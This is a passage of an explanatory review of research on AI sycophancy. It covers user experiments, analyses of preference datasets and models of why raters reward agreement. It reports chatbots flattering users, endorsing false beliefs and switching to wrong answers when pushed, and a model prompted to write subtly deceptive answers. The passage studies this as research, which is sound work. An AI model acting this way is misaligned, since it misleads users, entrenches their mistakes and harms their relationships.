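One explanation is that ordinary models are already so agreeable that extra agreement adds little. Naveed and Fain gave their four versions multiple-choice questions in which the user first stated a view. A model that ignored the user would match that view about half the time. The default version matched it 72% to 80% of the time, depending on the subject. It also averaged 4.41 out of 5 for satisfaction, which left little room for other versions to score higher.

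Alternatively, people may like the extra agreement but dislike the gushing that comes with it, so the two effects cancel out. With about 50 people for each version, the experiment may also have been too small to detect a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 points.

If the pattern holds, making an ordinary chatbot much more willing to disagree would lower its ratings, but making it more sycophantic than it already is would raise them only slightly. Training on such ratings would tend to keep a model agreeable without necessarily making it more so.

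### Choosing between three chatbots

The last of five studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested which kind of chatbot people prefer after trying several. Scores from separate groups cannot show this. In the study, 500 people were each asked to describe a personal situation they wanted advice on and discuss it briefly with three chatbots. One supported the user's views, one stayed impartial and presented several perspectives, and one questioned the user's views and offered counterarguments. The researchers labelled the chatbots Model A, B and C at random, then asked people which one they would most like to keep talking to.

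The sycophantic chatbot won 54.6% of the choices (273 out of 500), compared with the third expected from random choice. The paper's chi-squared value of 103.35 implies that the other two received 125 and 102. If people chose between only two chatbots in the same proportions, the sycophantic one would win roughly 69% of the time against the more popular of the other two and 73% against the less popular. Both figures are slightly above the 66% that the older research on reading choices implies for a forced choice between two items.

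When explaining their choice, people who picked the sycophantic chatbot were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, and more likely than those who picked the challenging one to say that it was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who picked the challenging chatbot more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

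The wording of the question probably matters a lot. The researchers asked participants which chatbot they wanted to keep talking to, and they seem to have chosen mainly for comfort. A company that asked which chatbot gave better advice might have found a narrower margin. Also, 45% of the participants turned down the sycophantic chatbot, which suggests that not everyone wants to be flattered.

### What people approve of and what serves them

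The experiments on personal conflicts suggest that people often do not give high ratings to the conversations that are good for them, so their preference for agreement can do harm. The sycophantic version made people one to two points more convinced that they had been in the right, a bigger effect than it had on any of their ratings of the chatbot. It also made them less willing to apologise, take the first step or change their own behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received the disapproving version apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the sycophantic one.

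If a company had run the live chats and asked its users to score them, its data would contain the 0.46-point advantage in quality but not the 0.49-point drop in willingness to repair the relationship, because feedback buttons don't measure that. A reward model trained on the scores would learn to score the sycophantic conversations higher.

Users also have trouble noticing sycophancy. If an assistant gives someone faulty code, the program eventually crashes and the user can complain. But someone who is told they were right to fall out with a sister may never find out that the answer was wrong, and the answer that misleads them also convinces them it was sound. Participants often described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

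This evidence has two weaknesses. The first is the lack of a firm standard for who was to blame. In the live chats nobody knew, so some of the people who felt vindicated may have been in the right, and in the imagined disputes the standard was a vote by Reddit users. The second is that Cheng and colleagues compared validation only with disapproval, so some of the difference in willingness to apologise may come from disapproval making people more contrite rather than sycophancy making them more stubborn. In a follow-up with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues compared sycophantic advice about conflicts with neutral advice, and found that a single conversation did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Blame is not the same as willingness to apologise, but the result suggests that a comparison with neutral advice would have shown a smaller effect.

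Lee reports that in Hall and Hart's experiment, people who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thinking more fully. People would therefore have ranked the two chatbots in opposite orders if asked about enjoyment and about how much they had learned, though those who felt they had learned more may not have.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week study in which they assigned 1,364 adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about possibly unwise things they had done or were considering, such as refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. The sycophantic group consistently rated their conversations as more helpful than the other two chatbot groups did, felt better afterwards, and were more inclined to act on the advice. By the end, they were slightly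 less satisfied with their real social life than the neutral group (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.20). The researchers found no lasting benefit to accompany the higher helpfulness ratings, including no gain in intellectual humility or in how well people felt others understood them.

Naveed and Fain's writing experiment found no clear harm from sycophantic feedback. Another 198 people wrote two emails, one to a shop about a wrong delivery and one to a property manager about a noisy neighbour, and revised them with feedback from one of the four versions. People with the accuracy-first version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for those with the mildly sycophantic version. On an AI judge's scale from 0 to 5, the drafts improved by 0.34 points with the accuracy-first version and by 0.24 with the most sycophantic one, but the final emails did not differ reliably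 after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first drafts.

The same paper also found a large gap in reliability, but in automated tests. When a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version still ended on the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the default and 9% for the most sycophantic version. Without that pressure, all four versions scored 53 to 54% on general knowledge questions. The participants never saw these tests, and the policy questions they discussed have no correct answer. They gave lower ratings to an assistant without knowing that it would be more reliable under pressure.

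### Agreement, disagreement or warmth?

Someone might rate an agreeing chatbot higher for at least three reasons. They may enjoy being agreed with. They may not particularly enjoy agreement but dislike being contradicted. Or they may respond to warmth, since agreeing answers are usually warmer.

An experiment could separate these explanations by giving users who believe the 10% brain myth a reply that agrees, one that corrects the belief, or one that explains how the brain works without commenting on the belief. Each reply could be warm or plain in tone. If people enjoy agreement, they should rate the agreeing reply higher than the one that makes no comment. If they only dislike contradiction, they should rate those two equally and the correction lower. If warmth is what matters, they should rate a warm correction about as highly as warm agreement. Nobody has yet run this full experiment,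 but several teams have run parts of it.

| Experiment | What it can separate | What stays mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues: affirming or disapproving replies, each in a warm or a plain style | The stance of a reply from its style | Liking agreement and disliking disapproval |
| Ibrahim and colleagues: sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots with the same instructions on tone | Liking agreement and disliking challenge | Agreement and the feeling of being understood |
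| Naveed and Fain: accuracy-first, default and two sycophantic versions | Ordinary and exaggerated sycophancy | Disagreement and bluntness |
| Hall and Hart: affirming, challenging and ordinary chatbots | Ordinary and deliberate affirmation | Liking agreement and disliking challenge |

A neutral chatbot is hard to build. Cheng and colleagues left one out because people often took neutral responses as implicit approval. An ordinary model can't serve as one either, because it agrees with users so often. Ibrahim and colleagues had the model write a normal reply, then used a second pass to remove any language that validated or affirmed the user.

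People still preferred agreement when the comparison was that neutral version. In a study of 391 people who discussed a personal situation, the sycophantic chatbot scored higher than the neutral one for emotional support (d = 0.54), making people feel valued (d = 0.73) and giving them certainty (d = 0.39). The neutral chatbot had not contradicted anyone, so a dislike of contradiction cannot explain these differences. But the two scored almost the same for practical advice and new perspectives (d = 0.07), so users did not confuse the extra support with better information.

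There is also some evidence that people hold disagreement against a chatbot. Tech Policy Press' *What research says about AI sycophancy* describes a 2025 preprint by Rathje and colleagues in which people discussed political topics such as gun control with an ordinary chatbot, one that validated their views, or one that challenged them. People saw the challenging chatbot as biased, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*. Similarly, the students in the death penalty experiment found more fault with the study that contradicted them. A rater who thinks an answer is biased will mark it down, and may believe that the low score has nothing to do with the disagreement.

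It is unclear how much of the total effect is a reward for agreement and how much is a penalty for being challenged. In the three-way choice, people who didn't choose the sycophantic chatbot split fairly evenly between the neutral one and the one that challenged them. A strong dislike of being challenged should push people toward the neutral chatbot, but those who dislike it most probably chose the sycophantic one, so this split leaves them out.

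The preference for affirming answers does not seem to come mainly from their warmth. In one of their experiments with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues wrote affirming and disapproving replies in two styles, one emotional, informal and personal, the other machine-like. Affirmation raised quality ratings and willingness to return, but style had no significant effect on either. Ibrahim and colleagues gave their sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots the same instructions about tone, and people still preferred the sycophantic one.

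These results rule out friendly phrasing as the whole explanation, but they cannot fully separate agreement from warmth, because telling someone that their decision makes sense is warm even in flat prose. The most common reasons for choosing the sycophantic chatbot were about feeling understood and at ease. An assistant might produce the same feeling by describing the user's situation accurately before disagreeing, but none of these experiments tested that.

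Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their results cannot separate the effect of agreement from the effect of tone, because their prompts changed both together. The accuracy-first version may have received low ratings because of how it disagreed. It was told to be respectful, but also to point out flaws in people's reasoning even when they hadn't asked, which would irritate many people who are otherwise happy to be corrected.

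In their last experiment, Rathje and colleagues separated validating the user from selecting facts that supported the user's side. Validation accounted for people's enjoyment of the conversation, while the one-sided facts made their attitudes more extreme and more certain. If that holds up, validation is what raises a sycophantic answer's rating, and the harm comes from the one-sided facts. An assistant could in principle keep some of the validation while presenting the facts fairly.

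### When flattery becomes noticeable

Agreement can also lower ratings. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) presents a questionnaire that measures how sycophantic a chatbot seems to people. Participants read a conversation between a chatbot and somebody else, then rated the chatbot on a range of statements. In two samples of 291 and 295 people, the ratings fell into three groups, which the researchers call uncritical agreement (supporting the user's viewpoint, not questioning assumptions), obsequiousness (excessive flattery, eagerness to please) and excitement (enthusiasm about the conversation).

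People's opinion of the chatbot depended on which of these they saw in it. The table shows correlations, which can range from −1 to 1, for the two samples in order.

| | Trust | Quality of information | Would use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excitement | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.26, 0.26 | 0.29, 0.32 |
| Uncritical agreement | −0.01, 0.02 | −0.08, 0.00 | 0.01, 0.07 |
| Obsequiousness | −0.26, −0.34 | −0.27, −0.33 | −0.18, −0.23 |

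People reading other people's chats seem not to care whether the chatbot agrees, but they like it to be enthusiastic and dislike it when it is obsequious. This is some of the best evidence against a general taste for agreement. However, chatbots that agreed more also tended to be more obsequious, with a correlation of 0.61 in one sample and 0.49 in the other, so the dislike of obsequiousness may hide a liking for agreement. A partial correlation, calculated from the published figures, can correct for this by comparing chatbots that seemed equally obsequious. Among those, more agreement goes with somewhat higher trust, with correlations of about 0.19 in the first sample and 0.23 in the second.

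These are only correlations, and the cause could run the other way, since a reader who already distrusts a chatbot is more likely to call its compliments excessive. Sun and Wang's experiment avoids this problem by controlling what the chatbot did. According to the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?*, participants discussed self-driving cars with one of four chatbots. Each chatbot either moved towards the user's opinion or kept its own, and its manner was either complimentary or neutral.

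When the chatbot adopted people's opinions in a neutral manner, they found it more authentic and trusted it more, but when it also complimented them, both effects reversed. Cheng and colleagues found a weaker version of this pattern, in which sycophantic replies gained less trust in the adviser's integrity when the style was warm than when it was plain.

Raters therefore do rate some sycophantic answers lower, but mostly when they can recognise the sycophancy, as with gushing praise. An assistant that calmly agrees with a user who is wrong can look like a well-informed adviser who has reached the same conclusion, so the user has no reason to mark it down.

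## How strong is the preference in the datasets used for training?

The chatbots in those experiments were designed to agree or disagree. Real feedback data contain whatever answers the models wrote, so a preference that is clear in an experiment could be weak or absent there. Three teams have measured this preference in datasets that developers use for training. Their measurements are fairly similar, but their conclusions differ, largely because only one team checked whether the user was right.

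### What predicts a win in Anthropic's data

Sharma and colleagues analysed hh-rlhf, the public dataset of crowdworkers' choices that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. They took 15,000 random pairs of responses from its helpfulness portion and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 24 questions, such as which response was more truthful, polite, funny or concise. GPT-4 could also judge the two equal. Two of the questions were about which response better matched the user's preferences, biases and beliefs, one covering those the user had stated and the other those the user had implied. The paper reports these two as a single feature, leaving 23 features in total.

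The researchers then used logistic regression to work out how much each feature helped a response to win. Each feature φ is +1 if response A has more of it, −1 if response B does, and 0 if they are equal. The regression finds a weight α for each feature, so that the weights together predict the workers' choices as well as possible:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

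The function σ turns any sum into a probability, and a sum of 0 gives 50%. If the weight for agreement were 0.24 and two responses differed only in that one agreed more with the user, the sum would be 0.24, and the response that agreed more would have about a 56% chance of being preferred.

The Bayesian regression starts with an assumption about the weights and revises it using the data. The starting assumption (a Laplace distribution centred on 0, with a scale of 0.01) is that each feature is as likely to hurt a response as to help it, and that its weight is close to zero. A feature gets a large weight only if many pairs support it.

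On 1,000 held-out pairs, the regression predicted the worker's choice 71.3% of the time using only a short list of labels. A 52-billion-parameter reward model, trained on the same data and given the full text, was right about 72% of the time.

No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement was always among the strongest features, regardless of which sixth of the data or which other feature the researchers excluded from the regression. An authoritative tone was sometimes stronger. Truthfulness also helped a response win.

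In the pair about the 10% brain myth, the warm answer would gain from agreeing with the user and lose from being less truthful. If agreement and truthfulness had equal weights, the two effects would cancel out, and the preference would depend on detail, confidence or style. The regression shows that agreement counted in an answer's favour, but not that workers usually chose a false answer that agreed with the user over a true one that didn't.

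The regression also gives agreement the same weight for every prompt, so it cannot show whether workers valued agreement more when the user was right. GPT-4's questions covered preferences as well as beliefs. If someone who hates mushrooms asks for a dinner recipe, an answer without mushrooms is better because it matches the user's preferences. Pairs like that increase the weight on agreement even if neither answer flatters the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), by Shapira, Benade and Procaccia, cites the regression when discussing why raters might reward agreement over truth. But the regression supports such a bias only as an average over all prompts, including the many where agreeing was reasonable.

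### Small gaps in four datasets

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with the experiments on personal conflicts, looks at subtler behaviour. It defines social sycophancy as protecting a user's self-image too much, and measures three forms of it in preferred and rejected responses: emotional validation, such as "you're right to feel this way"; indirectness, meaning hedges or vague suggestions in place of clear guidance; and accepting the user's framing of a problem without questioning it.

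The study used 1,445 requests for advice from three datasets (LMSys, UltraFeedback and PRISM) and 10,000 random pairs from hh-rlhf. GPT-4o labelled whether each response showed each behaviour.

| Share of responses showing the behaviour | Advice, preferred | Advice, rejected | hh-rlhf, preferred | hh-rlhf, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Indirectness | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
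| Accepting the user's framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

The differences in validation and indirectness are statistically significant but small. In 100 pairs of answers to requests for advice, about 38 of the preferred responses would offer emotional validation, compared with about 33 of the rejected ones.

The lack of a difference in framing is at least as informative, because accepting the user's framing is the closest of the three behaviours to failing to correct a mistake. An assistant does this when it responds to the myth that people use only 10% of their brains with exercises for unlocking the other 90%. Raters did not favour this behaviour in either sample. But many of the accepted premises may have been sound, which would hide a preference for accepting the bad ones.

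The same problem affects the validation figures. GPT-4o recorded whether a response validated the user's feelings, but not whether validation was appropriate. Someone who has just lost a parent should probably hear that grief is normal, and a rater who prefers that answer is judging well. One of the advice datasets, UltraFeedback, is also weak evidence of what human raters prefer, since its ratings come from GPT-4.

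### Counting the ties

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, tried to separate warranted from unwarranted agreement. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and kept the 41,783 in which the user made at least one claim. Of these, 18,060 came from hh-rlhf, 12,759 from Arena votes and 10,964 from Community Alignment, in which annotators in five countries each chose the best of four responses. For Community Alignment, the researchers compared the chosen response with each of the other three, which produced 32,891 pairs.

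An AI judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, scored how agreeable each response was, from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). The main result is a margin, calculated as how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Tied | Preferred response less agreeable | Margin | Win rate of the more agreeable response, without ties |
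|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

The last column is calculated from the others, leaving out pairs in which both responses are equally agreeable, since these don't indicate which kind raters favour. In 1,000 pairs from hh-rlhf, the preferred response is more agreeable in 355, less agreeable in 249, and equally agreeable in 396. Leaving out the 396 ties gives 604 pairs, and raters preferred the more agreeable response in 59% of them.

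The 10.6-point margin and the 59% win rate describe the same data. The margin measures how much agreement matters across the whole dataset. The win rate measures how often raters chose the more agreeable response when the two responses differed in agreeableness, and it is the better figure to compare with the experiments. It is well below the win rate of at least 69% that the sycophantic chatbot would have had in two-way choices in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues. On the scale that Hart and colleagues used for reading choices, it corresponds to an effect size of about 0.20, compared with their average of 0.36.

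This also fits the earlier regression. In hh-rlhf, the more agreeable response won 59% of the time before adjusting for other qualities, and Sharma and colleagues estimated the effect of any single feature at no more than about 56% after adjusting for the rest. The two teams defined agreement differently, so the match is only rough, but one would expect a drop like this if agreeable answers also tend to be more relevant or better written.

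### When the user is right and when the user is wrong

The AI judge labeled the validity of every claim to determine whether agreement was warranted. For example, "the Great Wall of China is visible from space" is invalid because evidence refutes it. "Turmeric cures arthritis" is unsupported, "remote work is more productive" is contested, and "my boss yelled at me today" is unverifiable. Other labels cover valid claims, partly valid claims, and claims that rest on faith or values. If a prompt contained several claims, the researchers classified it by the least valid one.

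This table gives the margin, in percentage points, for several kinds of claim.

| User's claim | hh-rlhf | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about facts | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
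| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is reasonable. Raters in all three datasets favoured the more agreeable response when users made valid factual claims. In hh-rlhf, the margin was much smaller for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones, and in Community Alignment the margin for invalid moral claims was slightly negative. Community Alignment's annotators also leaned against agreement when users made unsupported claims about themselves (−7.7).

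Arena is the exception, because its largest margin in the table, +23.4, is for invalid moral and interpersonal claims, where agreement does the most damage. In one of the researchers' own test cases, which illustrates this kind of prompt, a user whose landlord ignored black mould plans to "destroy his ratings" with reviews from several accounts. If about half of Arena's pairs in this category were tied, as in Arena overall, the more agreeable response won about 74% of the rest.

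That figure may be imprecise. The researchers reported every category with more than 100 pairs, and in a category with only about 100, half of them tied, chance could move the margin by about 13 points in either direction. A true margin of +10 would still be a preference for agreement with people who are wrong, but it would not stand out from the rest of the table. Community Alignment's true margin, measured at −2.3, could easily be zero.

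### Why the datasets differ

The datasets contain different kinds of conversation. About 92% of the hh-rlhf examples involve factual claims, compared with 59% in Community Alignment, where claims about morality, relationships and the user's own character are much more common. Arena has more invalid claims than hh-rlhf and the largest share of users who seem closed to criticism. Each dataset's average preference for validation therefore partly reflects what its users talked about.

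The strength of the preference varies with how open the user seems to criticism. Bhattacharjee and colleagues labelled users as low in openness if they were defensive or signalled that they wanted validation, and as high if they invited criticism. For valid claims in Arena, the margin was +21.8 with the least open users and +13.4 with the most open. When open users made invalid claims, Arena voters slightly preferred the less agreeable response (−3.5). Arena voters are first-party raters, so this fits the psychological finding that people welcome criticism when they have a use for it. But the margin for open users with invalid claims was positive in hh-rlhf (+6.7) and Community Alignment (+4.1), so openness does not reliably remove the preference.

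The stakes of the conversation had no consistent effect on the margin either. From low-stakes to high-stakes conversations, the margin rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Arena, fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in hh-rlhf, and stayed close to zero in Community Alignment.

The datasets also differ in their instructions and raters. Arena visitors vote for whichever answer they like, Anthropic's workers chose the more helpful and honest one, and Community Alignment recruited people in several countries to study differences in values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the Community Alignment raters may have judged answers more deliberately against their values. The comparison can't confirm this because the prompts, models and raters all differ between the datasets.

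Even in Community Alignment, where the average margin is near zero, annotators in the United States showed some preference for unwarranted agreement. Their margin for invalid factual claims was +10.1, which means that the more agreeable response won about 60% of the untied pairs, while their margin for contested claims about the user's own character was −14.2. These groups are small (375 and 267 pairs), but they suggest that opposite preferences can average out to near zero.

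### A general pull or a warranted one?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate, which undermines the simple account that raters teach models to flatter. Alternatively, raters may like agreement in general, which does harm only when the user is wrong. Both explanations predict positive margins for agreement when the user's claim is valid. Their predictions differ for pairs in which one response wrongly agrees or disagrees.

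The paper's appendix has the figures to test this. The AI judge marked responses that agreed with a claim they should have challenged, and responses that challenged a sound claim. The final column below is calculated from the two before it.

| Mistake and dataset | Only the preferred response made it | Only the rejected response made it | How often the mistaken response won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwarranted agreement, hh-rlhf | 8.8% | 6.4% | 58% |
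| Unwarranted agreement, Arena | 10.9% | 8.8% | 55% |
| Unwarranted agreement, Community Alignment | 6.6% | 6.5% | 50% |
| Unwarranted challenge, hh-rlhf | 5.9% | 8.5% | 41% |
| Unwarranted challenge, Arena | 2.2% | 6.3% | 26% |
| Unwarranted challenge, Community Alignment | 1.1% | 1.7% | 39% |

Unwarranted challenges lost most of the time, but unwarranted agreement won slightly more often than it lost in hh-rlhf and Arena, and about as often as it lost in Community Alignment. If raters only wanted accurate answers, both mistakes should have lost most of the time. The hh-rlhf and Arena results each come from more than 2,500 pairs, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

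The paper emphasises the net gaps, which are only +2.3, +2.0 and +0.1 percentage points. But the gaps are small mainly because the two responses made the same choice in 80% to 87% of pairs. Where they differed, unwarranted agreement was preferred at least half the time in every dataset. This is better evidence of a general preference for agreement than the paper's summary suggests, although 55% or 58% is still only a slight preference, far from a consistent one.

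Some of the apparent preference for agreement may reflect other qualities of the answers. These figures don't control for such qualities, and an answer that wrongly agrees can still be clearer or more useful than its rival. In Arena, the two answers usually come from different models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models and found that the larger and more capable ones were often more likely to drop a correct answer when a user objected. If the stronger model in an Arena pair also agrees more, it can win because it is stronger, and the votes will look like a preference for agreement. The regression on hh-rlhf controlled for many other qualities and still found an effect, so those qualities cannot easily explain the whole preference there.

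In some pairs, raters could not favor a correction because neither response contained one. In a check on hh-rlhf and Arena, the main AI judge marked 42% of all responses as unwarranted agreement. The two responses in a pair usually got the same label, so both must have been marked this way in roughly a third of the pairs.

### AI judges labelled everything

All three teams used AI judges to decide which responses were agreeable, because tens of thousands of pairs were too many to read by hand. Sharma and colleagues checked some of GPT-4's labels by hand and got similar results with Claude 2. Cheng and colleagues had three people label 450 examples, and GPT-4o matched the majority at least 83% of the time for each behaviour.

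Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared their judge with three human annotators on 299 responses, and it matched the majority on 92%. In all 24 disagreements, the judge flagged unwarranted agreement where most of the annotators found none. It may therefore have wrongly flagged some of the winning responses in the table above, which would make raters look more tolerant of unwarranted agreement than they were.

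The judges were much less reliable at deciding which of two responses was more agreeable, and the main margins depend on those decisions. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro relabeled the hh-rlhf and Arena pairs, any two of the three judges gave the same verdict (the first response, the second, or a tie) only 54% to 61% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was between 0.29 and 0.41.

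Random errors in judging which response is more agreeable would make the raters' preference look weaker than it is. Suppose raters prefer the more agreeable response 65% of the time, but the judge misidentifies the more agreeable response in one pair out of five. The measured rate would then be 59% (0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 35%).

Errors that all the judges share are harder to deal with, because they can push the result either way. A judge might rate a fluent, helpful answer as more agreeable simply because it is helpful. It might also repeat the user's misconception and label the claim valid. The three judges produced similar margins, from +7.1 to +10.6 in hh-rlhf, +8.6 to +10.2 in Arena and +1.5 to +3.4 in Community Alignment. The preference is therefore unlikely to come from one model's quirks, but it could still reflect a mistake that all three make.

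### What a model could learn from good ratings

Even raters with no bias could produce data that teach a model to agree too much. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 pairs in which one response agrees with the user and the other disagrees. If the user is right in 800 of them and the raters always choose correctly, the agreeing response wins 800 times. A reward model that can distinguish true claims from false ones can learn to favour accuracy from this data, but one that can't will learn only that agreement usually wins. It will then score agreeing answers higher on new prompts, including those where the user is wrong.

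Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that agreement is often warranted, but they raise the possibility that a model trained on a dataset full of valid claims could still learn a broader link between agreement and reward. How far this happens is unknown, since they did not train a model on any of the three datasets.

Blank and colleagues trained models, and their results show that inspecting the labels can guarantee little. They studied the preference data for OLMo 3, an open model. AI systems, not people, had produced these preferences, and the data looked almost ideal. About 6% of the chosen responses agreed with the user's stance, as did about 6% of the rejected ones. When only one response endorsed a premise, it was chosen 10.6% of the time if the premise was false and 87.3% of the time if it was true.

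Yet training on these data made the model much more sycophantic. The researchers asked it factual questions that it could answer correctly, then objected to its answers, for example with "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before this training and 32% of the time afterwards.

Blank and colleagues trace the change to the models that wrote the responses. In about half of the data, a large model that often gave in to objections wrote every chosen response, and a small model that rarely did so wrote every rejected one. The trained model seems to have picked up this difference from thousands of pairs that had nothing to do with agreement. When the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses in that half and trained on it alone, the rate fell to 0.6%. Removing the 60,000 pairs that looked most responsible for the change from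 the original data did not help.

This process differs from the one in the 1,000-pair example, and the researchers argue that their model did not learn a general rule that agreement is preferred. The process may also matter less for human ratings. In most of the remaining OLMo 3 data, GPT-4.1 chose between responses from a pool of 23 models, which is closer to how Arena votes are produced. Training on that part alone produced less than half of the increase.

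## Why do raters pick the agreeable answer, and does it matter who they are?

A rater who compares the two answers about the 10% brain myth might pick the one that endorses it for at least four reasons. The rater may have written the prompt and enjoy being told they were right. They may believe the myth too. They may not know which answer is correct. Or they may know the myth is false and still take the user's side, out of kindness or because the instructions say to judge answers as the user would.

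All four lead to the same click, but they differ in who should favour agreement and what should weaken the preference.

| Reason for picking agreement | Whose belief matters | Should independent raters show it? | What should weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoys being validated | The user's, who is also the rater | No | Giving the pair to somebody else |
| Shares the mistake | The rater's | Yes, if they hold the same belief | Choosing raters who know the subject |
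| Cannot tell which answer is right | Nobody's | Yes | More time, expertise or fact-checking |
| Sides with the user | The user's | Yes, even if they know better | Asking only which answer is more accurate |

Feedback data alone cannot separate the second reason from the fourth, but reversing the user's claim would. Suppose a user correctly writes that people use all of their brains, and the independent rater believes the myth that they don't. The rater will pick the answer that contradicts the user if going by their own beliefs, and the one that agrees if siding with the user.

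The best evidence for enjoyment as a reason comes from conversations about people's own lives, where people seemed to choose the sycophantic chatbot because it made them feel understood, not for better advice. The other three reasons may matter more for a claim about brains, which is less personal.

### Trusting an answer because it agrees

A rater who shares the user's mistake may prefer the answer that agrees with it without being vain or careless. In *Media Bias and Reputation* (2005; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2006), Gentzkow and Shapiro show that a reader who wants only the truth can have good reason to trust a source more when it agrees with them. In their example, a newspaper reports that scientists have achieved cold fusion, and a reader who thinks this very unlikely reasonably suspects that the newspaper has poor information or judgement. Bad sources contradict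 the truth more often than good ones, so a reader who is fairly sure of a belief should expect contradictions of it to come mostly from bad sources.

The same reasoning applies to an assistant. Suppose a user is 80% sure that people use only 10% of their brains, and thinks the assistant is equally likely to be excellent (always right) or mediocre (right 60% of the time). The user would then expect an excellent assistant to endorse the claim 80% of the time and a mediocre one 56% (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4). If the assistant agrees, the user's estimate of the chance that it is excellent rises from 50% to 59% (0.8 / (0.8 + 0.56)). If it corrects the user, that estimate falls to 31% (0.2 / (0.2 + 0.44)).

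This user is open to changing their mind, and the correction lowers their confidence in the myth from 80% to 50%. But the correction then seems only 50% likely to be right, while an agreeing answer would seem 94% likely to be right, so agreement is more likely to earn a thumbs-up. In a side-by-side comparison, the two answers contradict each other. If the user trusts both equally, the answers cancel out, and the user stays 80% sure of the myth and picks the agreeing answer.

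Gentzkow and Shapiro point out that the death penalty experiment by Lord and colleagues fits this account as well as it fits a taste for agreement. They also cite a survey in which nearly 30% of conservatives, but less than 15% of liberals, said they could believe all or most of what Fox News reported. More than 35% of liberals, but less than 20% of conservatives, said the same of National Public Radio.

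The ratings are still biased, because a developer wants to find out which answer is right and this user's rating mostly repeats what the user already believed. Suppose users are right about 80% of the claims that they are 80% sure of, and always prefer the answer that agrees with them. About 80% of their ratings will then favour the accurate answer, but the rating will be wrong every time the user needed correcting. More ratings from people with the same mistaken belief don't help, because they will also favour the wrong answer, however reasonable that choice is given what they believe.

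Gentzkow and Shapiro were mainly interested in what this does to newspapers. Suppose readers are 70% sure of one side of a story, and a newspaper's information is right 80% of the time. Readers expect a perfect newspaper to support their view 70% of the time, but an honest newspaper of this quality would do so only 62% of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). Contradicting the readers therefore looks like a sign of poor quality. If readers never learn the truth, the newspaper protects its reputation by misreporting some of the findings that go against them. In the most informative equilibrium of the model, the share it misreports is

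(2θ − 1)(1 − π) / (θ(1 − π) + (1 − θ)π),

where θ is the readers' confidence and π is the newspaper's accuracy. Here that comes to about 21%, just enough to bring its support for the readers' view up to 70%. This happens even though the readers want the truth and would be no worse off, and possibly better off, with honest reporting.

The incentive weakens when readers are likely to learn the truth later. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore expect less slant in weather forecasts and sports predictions than in reports from a foreign war. An assistant doesn't have a reputation to protect as a newspaper does, but its raters also have to judge a source they can't check. By this reasoning, a rating should be more trustworthy when the user has run the code or tried the recipe than when the user asked about history or who was to blame for a quarrel.

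### When raters cannot tell which answer is right

Sharma and colleagues tested which answer raters prefer when they have no stake in the claim. For each of their 266 misconceptions, they showed five crowdworkers a prompt in which a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment, followed by one answer that agreed and one that corrected the user and explained why. The minimal instructions told workers to choose the better answer without checking facts elsewhere. This produced 1,330 comparisons.

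The agreeing answers were unusually persuasive. The researchers told a model to deceive people subtly, had it write 4,096 answers for each misconception, and used a reward model to pick the best. They wanted to approximate what a highly capable but sycophantic assistant might write.

The workers still tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The easiest level included the claims that sound can travel through a vacuum and that climate change is a hoax. The hardest included the claims that it is dangerous to wake a sleepwalker and that veins look blue because of deoxygenated blood.

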